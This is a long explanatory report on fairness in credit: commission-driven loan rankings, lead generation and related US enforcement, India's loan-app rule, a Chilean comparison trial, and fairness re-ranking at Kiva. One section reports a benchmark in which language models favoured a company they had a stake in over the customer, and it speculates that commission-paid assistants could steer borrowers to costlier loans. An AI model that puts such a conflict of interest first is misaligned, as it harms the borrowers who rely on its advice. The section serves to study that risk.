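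Yang and colleagues also examined small trial loans, which cost less when they fail but are a less reliable test, because someone may repay a small loan and still default on a large one. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants just below the cut-off, and half of them would default on a $1,000 loan. Lending everyone the full amount could lose up to $50,000 of principal. If the lender offers $100 instead, and half of those who would default on the full loan repay the small one (the share the paper assumed), 25 people default and the lender loses at most $2,500. But a third of the 75 people who repay would default on the full loan. In the paper's model, trial loans slowed learning but could still be cheaper overall, particularly when many applicants would default on a full loan.

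Neither limit makes exploration fair. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no fairness rule for choosing whom to explore, so one group could get most of the chances. In a test on US census data, the method also failed to fully correct its estimates for non-White people with high incomes, because the data included only 1,080 of them. Thin-file borrowers could have the same problem.

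### Whether exploration closes the gap

In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated a lender making 10,000 decisions about people with credit scores from 1 to 10. A person's score rose by one if they repaid a loan, fell by one if they defaulted, and stayed the same if they were refused. The lender gained 0.2 units from each repaid loan and lost 0.8 on each default.

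The goal was equal opportunity, meaning that people who would repay are approved at the same rate in both groups. Three of the methods were meant to keep such gaps or costs within limits, but they had outcome data only for approved borrowers. They left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, about the same as a method that only maximised profit. This happened because, among approved borrowers, everyone who would repay has already been approved, so the rate is 100% in both groups and the measured gap is always zero.

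The researchers' own method estimated the missing outcomes and approved more uncertain applicants, which kept its data closer to the full population. It cut the gap to 0.03. The lender finished with 23% less money, but the totals appear to include the 1,000 units each lender started with, so profit fell by about 60%. A more cautious version refused the weakest applicants outright. Its gap was 0.05, and its profit fell by a little under half.

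Lee and colleagues simulated ten quarters of lending in which the lender explored by approving some borderline applicants, chosen at random, by predicted chance of repayment, or by how uncertain the prediction was. The paper's abstract suggests that exploration can change fairness outcomes, but in the results all three versions performed much like no exploration. Adding the likely gains and losses from refused applicants to the model's training goal worked better. When past data were biased, this method narrowed the gaps at little or no cost in profit. It gathers no new repayment data, so it depends on reasonable guesses about the people the lender refused.

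The two simulations differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Valdrighi and colleagues' method had an explicit fairness target and 500,000 training steps, while Lee and colleagues' lender had no such target and a limited exploration budget to use over nine quarters. Exploration may help mainly by supplying data to a lender that is already trying to close a gap.

Random approval also raises objections that a simulation can't settle. Two farmers with identical records could get different answers by chance, which Lee and colleagues warn might breach European non-discrimination law and strike customers as unfair. The benefits may also come too late. In an earlier experiment they cite, random strategies overtook a fixed rule only at the fiftieth step. A lender that updates its model every quarter would need more than twelve years to make fifty updates.

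## How comparison sites and lending apps order their offers

Lenders pay comparison sites, often through a commission for each completed loan, sometimes called a bounty. Because some lenders pay more than others, a site could put an expensive loan first even if it had corrected every bias in its data.

### What a commission does to the order

The score in the earlier fee example (chance of applying × chance of approval × fee) is the site's expected revenue from showing someone a loan. Ranking by it can cost a borrower a good deal of money. Suppose she wants $5,000 for three years and the site has two offers for her. (The numbers are invented.)

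| Loan | Chance she applies | Chance the lender approves | Commission | Expected revenue | Interest over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 60% | $100 | $6 | $979 |
| 22% | 8% | 70% | $250 | $14 | $1,874 |

The 22% loan ranks first only because it pays the site a higher commission. The borrower is slightly more likely to end up with the 12% loan (a 6.0% chance against 5.6%). If she takes the 22% loan instead, she pays about $900 more in interest and the site earns $150 more.

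The cheaper lender could win back first place by paying more than $233 per loan. That is almost a quarter of the interest it would collect, before its own funding costs and defaults, while the expensive lender's $250 is 13% of its interest. High rates leave more room for commissions, so a site that lets commissions affect its order will probably favour expensive loans even if nobody there intends it. (The room may be smaller than it looks, since expensive lenders often have more defaults to cover.)

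When a site ranks offers by commission, a lender that pays none scores zero, however good its loan is. The best option for the farmer from the earlier examples might be a credit union or a subsidised farm programme that doesn't pay for customers. The site may leave such a lender out, and she would have no way of noticing.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024), a policy statement for the agencies that enforce US consumer finance law, lists fees that lenders pay per click, application, offer or sale. Lenders often bid against each other for good positions and can target their bids at the kinds of customer they want. How much weight a site gives these payments, compared with factors such as price and the chance of approval, varies with its business model.

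When a lender pays per completed loan, the site earns nothing from a refused applicant. If the lender pays per application instead, the site earns the fee even when the applicant is refused, so the ranking formula no longer includes the chance of approval. A lender that refused nine applicants in ten could then stay in first place as long as it kept paying.

Deals based on volume can change the order from one day to the next. In one of the circular's examples, a lender pays only if it gets at least 1,000 applications within 14 days. Suppose the fee is $50 per application and the site has sent 960 by day 13. The last 40 applications would earn the site the full $50,000, or $1,250 each. The site could therefore show this lender first to a borrower who visits that day, although the loan is no better for her than it was a week earlier.

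### Selling borrowers' details

Some sites don't show a list of offers. They are run by lead generators, companies that collect details about people who want a loan and sell those details to lenders. The borrower fills in a form, which may look like a loan application, giving details such as her income and the amount she needs. Software then offers this "lead" to lenders and picks a buyer, sometimes the highest bidder. According to the CFPB's circular, this can happen so quickly that the borrower seems to go straight from the form to the loan.

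Suppose the farmer's form reaches three lenders. An online lender charging 45% bids $90 for her details, a bank charging 18% bids $25, and a credit union doesn't buy leads. The online lender wins, and the farmer sees only its offer. On a comparison site, she could scroll past it to the others. Measures of exposure and of the average price shown are almost useless here, because the losing lenders never appear on her screen. A fair comparison would need data on many borrowers and on which lenders bought their details.

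The circular cites lawsuits over this practice. In 2016 the CFPB alleged that D & D Marketing, which gathered and resold leads, chose buyers mainly by the price they would pay. In 2017 the FTC alleged that Blue Global promised to match applicants with the best interest rates and repayment periods but sold their applications indiscriminately. In a 2022 case against ITMedia, the FTC alleged that the "loan application" form itself was a deceptive way to collect people's information.

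Lead generators may also promise several lenders a fixed number of leads of a given quality. They then divide similar borrowers among the lenders, so two farmers with the same finances could get different offers because one lender had already filled its quota.

### The case for commissions

Commissions let borrowers use comparison sites for free. Without them, a site would have to charge its users or find public funding, and the people who most need to compare loans may be the least able to pay.

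A site that earns commissions on completed loans also has a reason to consider how likely each lender is to approve the borrower. *Search and Negotiation with Biased Beliefs in Consumer Credit Markets* (Berwart, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) found that only 51% of formal applications for consumer loans succeeded among the loan seekers surveyed in Chile. Of those who got a loan, 30% said they chose the lender because it approved them quickly, and 20% because it was the only one that made them an offer. A list ordered by price alone would put a lender advertising 9% first even if it refused 19 of every 20 applicants like the borrower in the example.

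This is a good argument for counting the chance of approval, but it doesn't justify ranking loans by commissions that differ between lenders. If both lenders in the example paid $100, the scores would be $6.00 for the 12% loan and $5.60 for the 22% loan, and the cheaper one would come first. The site would still be free and would still take the chance of approval into account. It could also accept different commissions but ignore them when ranking, which the CFPB's circular treats as less of a concern.

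But the site's expected revenue from the top position would fall from $14 to $6. To get back to $14 with equal commissions, it would have to charge every lender about $233. Cheap lenders might then raise their rates or leave the site. A site with competitors may not be able to afford this change alone, which is one reason to set a rule for all sites.

### A site that sold its rankings

LendEDU, a US website that compared student loans, personal loans and credit cards, told visitors that its information was "objective", "accurate" and "unbiased". In a complaint announced in 2020, the FTC alleged that LendEDU sold its rankings to the highest bidder, including a list of the top nine companies for refinancing student loans.

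The FTC also alleged that LendEDU's employees, or their family, friends and associates, had written or made up 90% of 126 reviews of the company on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. It said all of those reviews gave five stars. If so, borrowers who checked Trustpilot to see whether LendEDU was trustworthy would have found mostly praise from people connected to the company.

LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. The FTC's final order prohibits it from misrepresenting how objective its rankings are or how much payments influence its content, including tables of interest rates. The order does not prohibit paid rankings. A site that openly ranked lenders by what they paid would avoid the false claim at the centre of the case, but its visitors would see the same loans in the same order.

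### Promises of approval

Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers, which often ended in refusals, show a weakness in the argument that commissions reward likely approvals. The company gained nothing from a refusal, but it lost nothing either. Suppose a more confident message raises the share of users who apply from 8% to 10%, and the lender still approves 70% of applicants. The site's revenue rises by a quarter, but so does the number of refused applicants, who are left with marks on their credit reports.

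According to the FTC, some of Credit Karma's offers came with small print stating that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card. For some offers, almost a third of applicants were refused, about three times the rate implied by that small print. The FTC also reported that Credit Karma's training materials for customer service staff listed a typical user complaint that began "I was declined for a pre-approved credit card offer".

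The FTC's order against Credit Karma became final in January 2023, and in October 2024 the agency sent affected users more than $2.5 million, according to *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC*. The payments compensated users for wasted time, not for lower credit scores.

Both cases were based on false statements, which are easier to prove than a biased ranking. Neither addressed whether a site that makes no false claims may list a worse loan first because the lender pays the site more.

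### The US circular and its withdrawal

US law prohibits "abusive" practices in consumer finance, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in her interests. In a February 2024 circular, the CFPB argued that people reasonably rely on a site that offers to match them with loans, or that claims to find them the "best" or "right" offer. Such a site may be exploiting that reliance if it gives better positions to lenders that pay more.

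This reading went further than the FTC's cases. A site could break the law through the role it played, even if it never explicitly claimed to be objective, and an enforcer wouldn't have to prove substantial injury to borrowers, as it would for an "unfair" practice. In the $5,000 example, the higher commission and the better position it led to would be evidence of abuse, even without counting the $900. The circular didn't apply to advertisements that a site keeps clearly separate from its results, such as banners.

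Circulars don't bind companies or courts. The CFPB withdrew this one on May 12, 2025, as part of a withdrawal of nearly 70 guidance documents. The ban on abusive practices is in a statute, so it still stands, and state attorneys general can enforce it too. But the withdrawal ended the bureau's public commitment to apply the ban to rankings, which removed some of the pressure on sites to change them.

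Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 168* (2026) in April 2026. The resolution would strip the withdrawal of legal effect under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. It went to the Senate's banking committee, where Modern Action, a site that tracks bills, still listed it at the end of August 2026.

Warren's resolution seems unlikely to pass. In May the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) opposed 19 resolutions to undo the bureau's withdrawals and warned of a veto. The White House argued that the withdrawn guidance was unlawful and arbitrary, and cited an estimate that CFPB policies cost households between $237 billion and $369 billion from 2011 to 2024, partly by reducing the supply of credit. That estimate covers all the bureau's policies, so it is little help in judging a document on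 rankings. The day after the statement, the Senate rejected every such resolution that came up, most of them by voice vote, including one on digital marketing companies, according to the Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Wednesday, May 13, 2026* (2026). The closest vote, on medical debt collection, was a 50–50 tie. Warren's resolution did not come up that day.

### India's rule on loan apps

India regulates the list of offers that loan apps show borrowers. Many Indian loan apps work with several lenders. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, an app would typically match a borrower with one of them without naming the lender when she applied. The central bank proposed a rule on this in April 2024. The final version (Reserve Bank of India, 2025) took effect on November 1, 2025, and covers any app or other agent that has agreements with more than one lender.

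Such an app must show the borrower all the offers that match her request and name the lenders that didn't match. For each offer, it must give the lender, the amount, the repayment period, the yearly cost including fees, the monthly repayment and any penalty charges. It must treat similar borrowers consistently and document its method for matching borrowers with lenders, including every change to it. It may not push one lender's product or use misleading design. A ranking doesn't count as pushing a product if the app publicly disclosed the metric behind it in advance.

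Naming the lenders that didn't match is unusual and could be useful, because borrowers can see that a filter removed some. They don't learn why, however, and the rule covers only lenders that have an agreement with the app, so a cooperative bank that doesn't pay for customers would still be missing.

The part about disclosed metrics doesn't require the metric to be good for the borrower. Suppose the $5,000 borrower has a third offer, at 22% over five years, with a 65% chance of approval. Three apps could each disclose a reasonable-sounding metric and each recommend a different loan.

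| Metric the app discloses | Loan in first place | Monthly repayment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | 12% over three years | $166 | $979 |
| Chance of approval | 22% over three years | $191 | $1,874 |
| Monthly repayment | 22% over five years | $138 | about $3,290 |

An app that earned more from long, expensive loans could choose the third metric and comply with this part of the rule. Borrowers could still see the yearly cost beside each offer, which would help protect those who knew to look for it.

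In late November 2025, less than a month after the rule took effect, the Reserve Bank of India consolidated its instructions into a new set of directions. For non-bank lenders, digital lending is now a chapter of a longer text on credit, last updated in July 2026. The Reserve Bank said suggestions for regulatory changes were outside the scope of the consolidation, so the substance of the rule should have carried over.

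Outsiders would find it hard to check how apps apply the rule. Each lender is responsible for making sure that the apps it works with comply. The ranking metric has to be public, but the matching method only has to be documented. To find out whether an app treats similar borrowers consistently, someone would need to compare many borrowers' lists, which the rule doesn't require anyone to publish.

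Britain has a stricter rule for a much smaller market. Its Financial Conduct Authority requires sites that compare payday loans to list them from lowest to highest total cost, regardless of what lenders pay the sites. The rule would prevent a payday site from doing what the $5,000 example describes, but it doesn't cover ordinary three-year loans. Ranking loans by price also brings back the problem of refusals.

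### A trial with 112,063 loan seekers

The largest body of experimental evidence on whether comparison helps borrowers comes from Chile. Berwart and colleagues worked with the country's financial regulator, which showed Google ads to people searching for loans. Between November 2021 and June 2023, 112,063 people joined the study, and 46,051 of them reached the stage that tested the comparison tool.

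A participant entered her details into the tool and saw a bar chart of the interest rates that similar people had got on similar loans in the previous six months, drawn from records of more than 1.8 million loans. The tool did not list lenders, but she could pick two rates and compare what they would cost her in pesos. Other participants, chosen at random, saw either a short video about credit terms or a simpler tool that estimated only how much they would save by trying more banks.

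Among people who later took out a loan, 73% had expected a lower rate than they got, by an average of 14 percentage points. Three-quarters underestimated how much rates vary. Seeing the chart raised the average rate people expected by 16 percentage points.

Participants did not try more lenders, although the researchers had reason to think they would, but they did bargain more. The share who negotiated rose by 3.7 percentage points, or 39%, and participants reported 13% more offers, at rates about 12% lower. The researchers suggest that a counter-offer reveals what the borrower knows. If a bank offers 30% and she asks for 10%, the bank concludes that it can't satisfy her and doesn't improve its offer, but it may agree if she asks for 25%. Consistent with this, the tool had no effect on negotiation among people who had underestimated rates by more than 30 points or had overestimated them.

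The simpler tool changed nothing. Telling people that it pays to shop around, without showing them the rates, was not enough.

### Lower rates in the survey but not in the records

The reported savings may be unreliable because they come from a phone survey that about 15% of the people contacted completed. In the regulator's records, which cover everyone who took out a loan, the tool had no overall effect on interest rates. It increased people's likelihood of getting a loan by about one percentage point, a 5% relative increase.

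Berwart and colleagues think both results can be true. Suppose that without the tool 20 people borrow at 25%. With it, the same 20 negotiate a rate of 24.5%, and one more person, whom banks see as riskier, gets a loan at 35%. The average rate is still 25%, although the original 20 pay less. In support of this explanation, rates were lower on loans that participants took out very soon after seeing the tool, and the effect faded as the number of extra borrowers grew. People who borrowed within about a week were also more likely to answer the survey, which would make the savings look larger in the survey data. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and a survey with so few respondents could also mislead in other ways.

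The rise in borrowing is therefore the firmer finding. It is also more relevant to access, because it comes from loan records rather than clicks. The great majority of participants who failed to get a loan went without the purchase or investment they wanted it for. It is less clear whether the extra loans were affordable, particularly if they went to people who paid high rates.

A newer version of the paper, which Berwart and colleagues released in 2026, reports the same main conclusions.

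### Who gains from comparing

The tool did most to correct the expectations of people who were younger, poorer or less educated, had little experience of banks, or wanted small loans. Their expectations had been the least accurate. But the researchers detected no difference between kinds of borrower in the tool's effect on negotiation, interest rates or the chance of getting a loan. So it doesn't seem to have favoured either well-off or disadvantaged borrowers.

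The trial may not have reached the most excluded people. Everyone in it had gone looking for a loan online, and those who borrowed were younger and better off than Chilean borrowers in general. About two-thirds had a bank account. The chart was based on loans that banks had granted, so someone whom every bank would refuse would see the rates of people with similar details who had been approved.

The study's cheapest intervention was to ask a random three-quarters of participants what rates they expected and how many banks they would try. Being asked led people to try 4% more institutions and, according to official records, lowered their rates by 1.2%. At the average Chilean rate of 25.8%, that would save only about $27 on a typical loan of $4,488 over three years. The reduction was almost 10% in the survey data, which is another reason to treat those data with caution.

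### When the listed rates are wrong

Ordinary comparison sites gave inaccurate quotes in the same study. Chile has two main ones, and only 12% of participants had used either. Berwart and colleagues entered the participants' loan requests into these sites, and in 74% of cases the quote was lower than the rate the person actually got. Neither site collects information about the borrower, so each shows the same rates to people with high and low incomes.

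Ordering loans by price works less well when lenders charge more than they advertise. If one lender advertises 15% but charges a borrower 24%, while another advertises 20% and keeps to it, even an honest ranking by advertised rate puts the first lender on top. Borrowers with the weakest applications would probably face the largest gaps between advertised and actual rates. India's requirement to show offers that match the borrower's own request comes closer to solving this, provided the lender has priced the borrower's application before the app displays the offer.

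Standard information can help borrowers even without a ranking. Chile simplified and standardised loan quotes and contracts in 2011 and 2012, and Truffa, Sheisha Kulkarni and Gonzalo Iberti estimate that this lowered interest rates by 1.8 percentage points. Their estimate comes from a market model fitted to loan records, not a randomised trial, so it depends on assumptions about how borrowers and banks behave.

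Trials could show whether the Chilean results hold in other countries. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Assessing the Impact of a Centralized Credit Comparison Platform* describes a study in Mexico in which researchers will also interview banks about whether the platform changes their prices and lending decisions. Results are due in 2027. *Personalized Loan Comparison Information for Prospective Borrowers*, from the same organization, describes a smaller pilot in Uganda that will record which lender people choose and the loan's total cost. The Chilean tool had no commissions and didn't rank lenders, so its results can't be assumed to apply to commercial sites that have commissions and rankings.

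### Loan advice from AI assistants

Borrowers can now ask an AI assistant to recommend a loan instead of using a comparison site. The assistant might name only one or two lenders. If it earned commissions, the same formula could decide which lenders it named, and borrowers would be less likely to notice because they couldn't scroll down to see lower-ranked offers. Paid content would also be harder to keep visibly separate from advice if both appeared in the same sentence.

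The CFPB's circular treated chatbots that help people choose financial products as comparison tools. One of its examples was a tool that asks about a borrower's preferences, perhaps through a chatbot, and then presents a "match" chosen for the operator's benefit. The questions make the borrower more likely to trust the match. With the circular withdrawn, US regulators have no current guidance written for these chatbots. In India, the rule for loan apps would probably require an assistant that had agreements with several lenders to show every matching offer, but it probably would not cover an assistant that only summarised public web pages.

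There is little public evidence on how AI assistants present loans, and existing tests cover only related questions. *FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In one test, each model read a description of a bank customer and predicted whether that person would default. The test then changed only the customer's age, sex or race and checked whether the prediction changed. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, did particularly well on this test.

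A second test, for conflicts of interest, paired a company whose share price had risen with one whose price had fallen. The model's instructions mentioned an ownership stake in one of them. A model that put the customer first would prefer the rising company whoever owned it. All 11 models had notable shortcomings.

A stake in a company is a reasonable stand-in for a commission from a lender, so the result is a warning about assistants that recommend loans. But that test involved predicting share prices, not advising borrowers, and the credit test used yes-or-no predictions and didn't vary where the customer lived. Researchers could test loan advice directly by sending an assistant the same request from the farmer and from a salaried applicant in a city, changing one detail at a time, and recording which lenders it names and at what rates. They would then need to repeat the test with a commission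 attached to one lender, because an assistant could treat every borrower alike and still send them all to the loan that pays it the most.

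## Re-ranking loans to reach overlooked borrowers

Even if a site corrects its data for position and ignores commissions, it can still show some loans to almost nobody because lenders prefer other loans. Re-ranking addresses this after the ranking model has produced its list. A second program reorders the list to meet another goal as well, such as showing more loans from a neglected region. The site doesn't have to retrain or replace its model.

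### Building a list one pick at a time

The method in *Personalized Fairness-aware Re-ranking for Microlending*, by Weiwen Liu and colleagues, fills the new list from the top. For each place, the software picks the remaining loan with the highest score:

score = λ × predicted preference + (1 − λ) × bonus

The predicted preference is the ranking model's estimate of how much this lender would like the loan. If the new list has no loans from the same group yet, the bonus equals the weight the site has given that group. Otherwise, the bonus is zero. The site sets λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, and at 1 the software keeps the original order.

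Suppose λ is 0.6 and there are two groups, each with a weight of 0.5. Loans A and B come from one region and loan C from another.

| Loan | Region | Predicted preference | Score for first place | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 0.9 | 0.74 | Already picked |
| B | North | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| C | South | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The list starts empty, so all three loans get the bonus (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2) and A takes first place. The list now includes a northern loan, so B loses its bonus and drops to 0.48. C keeps its bonus and takes second place with 0.56.

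The result depends heavily on λ. C ranks above B at any value below about 0.71, but at 0.8 B scores higher, 0.64 to 0.58. Whoever chooses λ at the site in effect decides how much lender preference to give up for variety.

A group gets its bonus only once. If the South had a second loan, D, with a predicted preference of 0.55, it would score 0.33 for third place, below B. C's promotion would not help D's borrower. With two groups, the software can promote only one loan this way, however long the list is.

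This limit comes from web search, where the bonus originated. Someone who searches for "jaguar" may mean the car or the animal, so a good page of results covers both, and one good result for each may be enough. But a region with hundreds of borrowers benefits much less from one place on a page.

### Coverage and accuracy on Kiva's records

Liu and Burke tested an earlier version of the method in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, with a slightly different formula but the same one-time bonus. Their groups were the eight world regions Kiva sorted its loans into. They merged similar loans into types, then kept only types with at least ten funders and only lenders who had backed at least ten types. That left 6,410 loan types and 9,999 lenders, about 6% of the lenders in the original data. Kiva didn't offer recommendations at the time, so the lists were hypothetical.

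Before re-ranking, Asia had 25% of the loan types but 38% of the recommendations, while Oceania had 2% of the types but only 0.2% of the recommendations.

The researchers measured fairness by coverage, the share of the eight regions that appeared in the average list. They measured accuracy with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when loans the lender funded appear near the top. Re-ranking raised coverage from 34% to about 69%, or from fewer than three regions per list to between five and six, and reduced accuracy by 5%.

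The original lists were already poor at predicting which loans lenders would fund. Their nDCG was 0.103, and a 5% loss takes it to about 0.097. The test therefore shows that a site can double the variety of regions with little loss of accuracy when its lists are inaccurate to begin with.

Coverage also counts a small region the same as a large one. In a list of ten loans that covered all eight regions, Oceania would have at least 10% of the places, five times its share of the loan types. Liu and Burke suggested that later versions account for how many loans each region has on offer.

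### Lenders who like variety

Some lenders back the same kind of loan every time, and promoting other loans to them may waste the places. The personalised version of the method multiplies the bonus by each lender's openness to variety, which it measures by entropy:

openness = −sum over groups of (share of past loans × log of that share)

Entropy is zero for a lender who has backed only one group and highest for a lender who has backed all groups equally. With two groups and logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. In the example, B's score for second place stays at 0.48, and C's score depends on the lender.

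| Lender's ten past loans | Openness | C's score for second place | Loan in second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in one region | 0 | 0.36 | B |
| 9 and 1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | B |
| 8 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.50 | C |
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | C |

A difference of one loan out of ten in a lender's history determines whether the lender sees C in second place. That is a lot of weight to put on a history that depends partly on what the site showed in the past. New lenders have no history, a problem that Liu and Burke left for later work.

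Personalising the bonus made almost no difference to coverage on the Kiva data. Both versions reached between 69% and 70% for the same loss of accuracy.

Sonboli, Eskandanian and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to several features of a loan at once in *Opportunistic Multi-aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-ranking*. For example, a lender might fund only women but in any country, so the software could vary the country but not the borrower's sex. They report a better balance of accuracy and fairness than earlier re-ranking methods.

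### Several goals competing over time

A site usually has several neglected groups, and it can't plan everyone's lists in advance because only some lenders visit on any day. A plan that is fair across all lenders may never reach the ones who would have seen the promoted loans. (Emails are an exception, since the site can send them to everyone.)

SCRUF, the system in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, adjusts its recommendations as lenders arrive. Each fairness goal has its own program, which checks how close the recommendations shown to the last 100 lenders came to meeting it. In the Kiva experiment, the goals were for loans of the protected size to make up 30% of recommendations and loans from the 16 least-funded countries to make up 20%.

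Suppose the recent shares are 15% for the size group and 16% for the countries. The first goal is half met and the second is 80% met, so the shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose also that the next lender's openness is 0.4 for loan size and 0.8 for countries. SCRUF can combine these figures into a priority for each goal:

priority = shortfall × openness²

The size goal gets 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 and the country goal gets 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which goals influence the list:

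- "Least fair" ignores the lender's openness and picks the goal that is furthest behind, which here is loan size.
- "Lottery" picks one goal at random, with a 38% chance for loan size and 62% for countries.
- "Weighted" lets both goals influence the list, with weights of 38% and 62%.

The software then uses one of four voting rules to combine the chosen goals with the recommender's own ranking. The simplest adds points to every protected loan. The Borda count adds up each loan's positions in the different rankings. The other two, Copeland and Ranked Pairs, compare loans two at a time and favour the one with most of the voting weight.

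On the Kiva data, adding points kept the most accuracy but improved fairness the least, and Copeland did the reverse. Under the weighted method, each of the two fairness goals had so little influence that the recommender's ranking usually prevailed in the pairwise comparisons, and the lists barely became fairer. A site could therefore add a fairness goal and report that it was running, even though it had almost no effect.

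The "least fair" method had a different weakness. In simulated data, it kept choosing the harder goal while arriving lenders had little interest in it, so the other goal got few chances.

In these experiments, SCRUF also couldn't promote a loan that the recommender left out, because it reordered only the 50 loans the recommender returned for each lender. About 4% of all loans were of the protected size. If the 50 had the same mix, two would be of that size, one fewer than a ten-loan list needs to reach 30%. Any re-ranker that starts from a short list has a similar limit, as does a ranking applied after an eligibility filter.

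The Kiva part of this research used 2017 lending records, and the researchers call their evaluation very preliminary. They expect Kiva to need five to ten goals, not two.

### Loans that get stuck

Burke and colleagues describe Kiva's own live test, which dealt with loans that miss the early rush of funding and then wait for weeks. Kiva had partly caused this delay by promoting new loans and loans about to expire.

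Kiva estimated that promoting the loans least likely to fill could lead to about 2,000 more funded loans a year. At roughly $800 each, that is $1.6 million, or about 1% of what its lenders funded in 2025.

To find these loans, the team trained 30 models, one for each day of the listing period. The model for day 10, for example, predicted whether a loan would still lack full funding on its tenth day. The models used 74 features, including details of the loan and how often visitors had viewed it. Most of the models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small sets of yes-or-no rules.

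Every day, the software gave each loan a failure score, using the model for loans of that age. It then drew a pool of 100 loans at random, weighted by score, so a loan with a score of 0.9 was three times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.3. The 20 loans in the pool with the highest scores went into a new row on the page, labelled "Spotlighted by Kiva".

The random draw shows more loans over time than a plain ranking by score, which could show the same 20 every day. But with only 20 places, many loans can still go unseen. Suppose the site lists 2,000 loans, half with a score of 0.9 and half with 0.3. The row would consist entirely of 0.9 loans, each with a 2% chance of a place on a given day. Over a 30-day listing, each would have a 45% chance of appearing at least once, and an 11% chance of appearing at least once among the four loans a visitor sees without paging.

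Kiva added a new row and left its other rows as they were, so this isn't quite re-ranking. The team worried that changing a familiar row might put off active lenders, whereas lenders who weren't interested in a new one could skip it.

### The 20-day test

Software normally chooses ten of about 20 possible rows and orders them by how often visitors add loans from them to their baskets. For 20 days in 2021, Kiva switched this software off for the sessions in the test and fixed the layout. Some visitors saw the usual page, with a personalised row at the top and a row of loans to groups of borrowers beneath it. Others saw the same page with the Spotlight row in place of the groups row.

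The groups row was a demanding comparison, since only the personalised row did better at getting visitors to add loans to their baskets. Among visitors who weren't logged in, those shown the Spotlight row still added loans from it 126% more often than the others did from the groups row. Among logged-in visitors, the difference was 38%. The other nine rows showed no statistically significant change. Kiva then made the Spotlight row a permanent option for the software that lays out the page.

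The larger percentage increase, among anonymous visitors, probably matters less because they start from a much lower rate. Kiva didn't publish the basket rates, only the differences between them. But if anonymous visitors added a loan from the groups row in 1 of every 1,000 sessions and logged-in lenders did so in 20, the Spotlight row would bring 1.3 more additions per 1,000 anonymous sessions and 7.6 more per 1,000 logged-in sessions. The test had about 53% more anonymous sessions than logged-in ones, which isn't nearly enough to make up the difference.

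### Reading the basket figures

The Spotlight row was meant to shorten funding times, but Burke and colleagues don't report whether it did. They also don't report how many of the loans in baskets received money, or whether borrowers repaid promoted loans as reliably as others. Kiva built 30 models to predict funding, so it must have had the funding records. Comparing how many Spotlight loans and how many similar loans outside the row were fully funded would have tested the idea much more directly.

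An earlier experiment on Kiva did measure lending. *Recommending teams promotes prosocial lending in online microfinance* (2016) describes a large randomised trial that recommended lending teams to members. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, members who opened the emails and joined a team raised their lending to $392, more than 15 times what the median Kiva lender contributes in a lifetime. The increase disappeared after a week, perhaps because lenders were waiting for repayments before lending again. If lenders have a limited amount to relend, a successful row of recommendations might only change which loans they fund.

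The lack of change in the other rows is some evidence that the Spotlight row did not draw additions away from them, but small losses could have gone undetected. In the invented figures for logged-in lenders, the Spotlight row gained 7.6 additions per 1,000 sessions. If each of the nine other rows lost 0.5, their combined loss would be 4.5, more than half the gain. The published results don't include a total for the page, which would have shown such losses.

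The Spotlight row also differed from the groups row in its loans, their order and its label, which sounds like a recommendation from Kiva. Kiva ordered the groups row by popularity, and loans to groups are often larger than loans to individuals. Visitors may have responded to the Spotlight row because of its label or because it was new. To separate these effects, Kiva could have put randomly chosen loans under the same label.

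The improvement may have come from attention that group borrowers lost, because the test page had no groups row. Larger loans tend to fill more slowly on Kiva, so some of these groups were probably overlooked too. The test measured losses in the remaining rows but not losses to group borrowers.

Kiva's lenders are also unusual because they earn no interest, so an overlooked loan pays them no less than a popular one, and many of them lend to help someone. For an investor who lends for profit, a loan still unfunded after five days may be a sign that its interest rate is too low for its risk.

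The result matters despite these weaknesses. Kiva prominently displayed loans that its models predicted would fail, and visitors chose them more often than the loans they replaced. Few organisations had published a live test of any fairness measure in a recommender by then.

Whether such a row brings anyone new credit depends on the local lending partners, since most listed borrowers already have their money. Lin and Lin (2024), in *Does FinTech Improve Financial Inclusion?*, compared microfinance institutions before and after they joined Kiva. The benefits went mainly to institutions that raised a large share of their funds there, which expanded relative to those that relied on Kiva less. Faster funding could therefore help a partner that depends on Kiva reach new borrowers, but may do little for one with plenty of other money. The Spotlight models predicted which loans would be slow to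 fund, but did not identify partners that were short of funds.

### Is the trade-off an artefact?

Most research on re-ranking, including the tests by Liu and Burke, finds that improving fairness reduces accuracy somewhat. Burke and colleagues argue that this trade-off may partly result from testing on historical data, which mix lenders' preferences with the effects of what the site showed them.

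Tests on old lending records penalise the loans that re-ranking is meant to promote. Suppose a site showed loan B to 100 lenders and six funded it, but it never showed them loan C. The record has no contributions from those lenders to C, so if a researcher tests a new list with C in B's place, the swap appears to lose six contributions. If the site had shown C, five lenders might have funded it, and the loss would then have been only one.

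The live test is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it seems, though. Kiva replaced a row that wasn't personalised and left the personalised row at the top of the page, where lenders' strongest preferences count most. It didn't test replacing loans that suited a lender well with overlooked ones, which would be more likely to produce a trade-off. Burke and colleagues also contrast their finding with a 2018 study by Rishabh Mehrotra and colleagues, in which fairness left users worse off.

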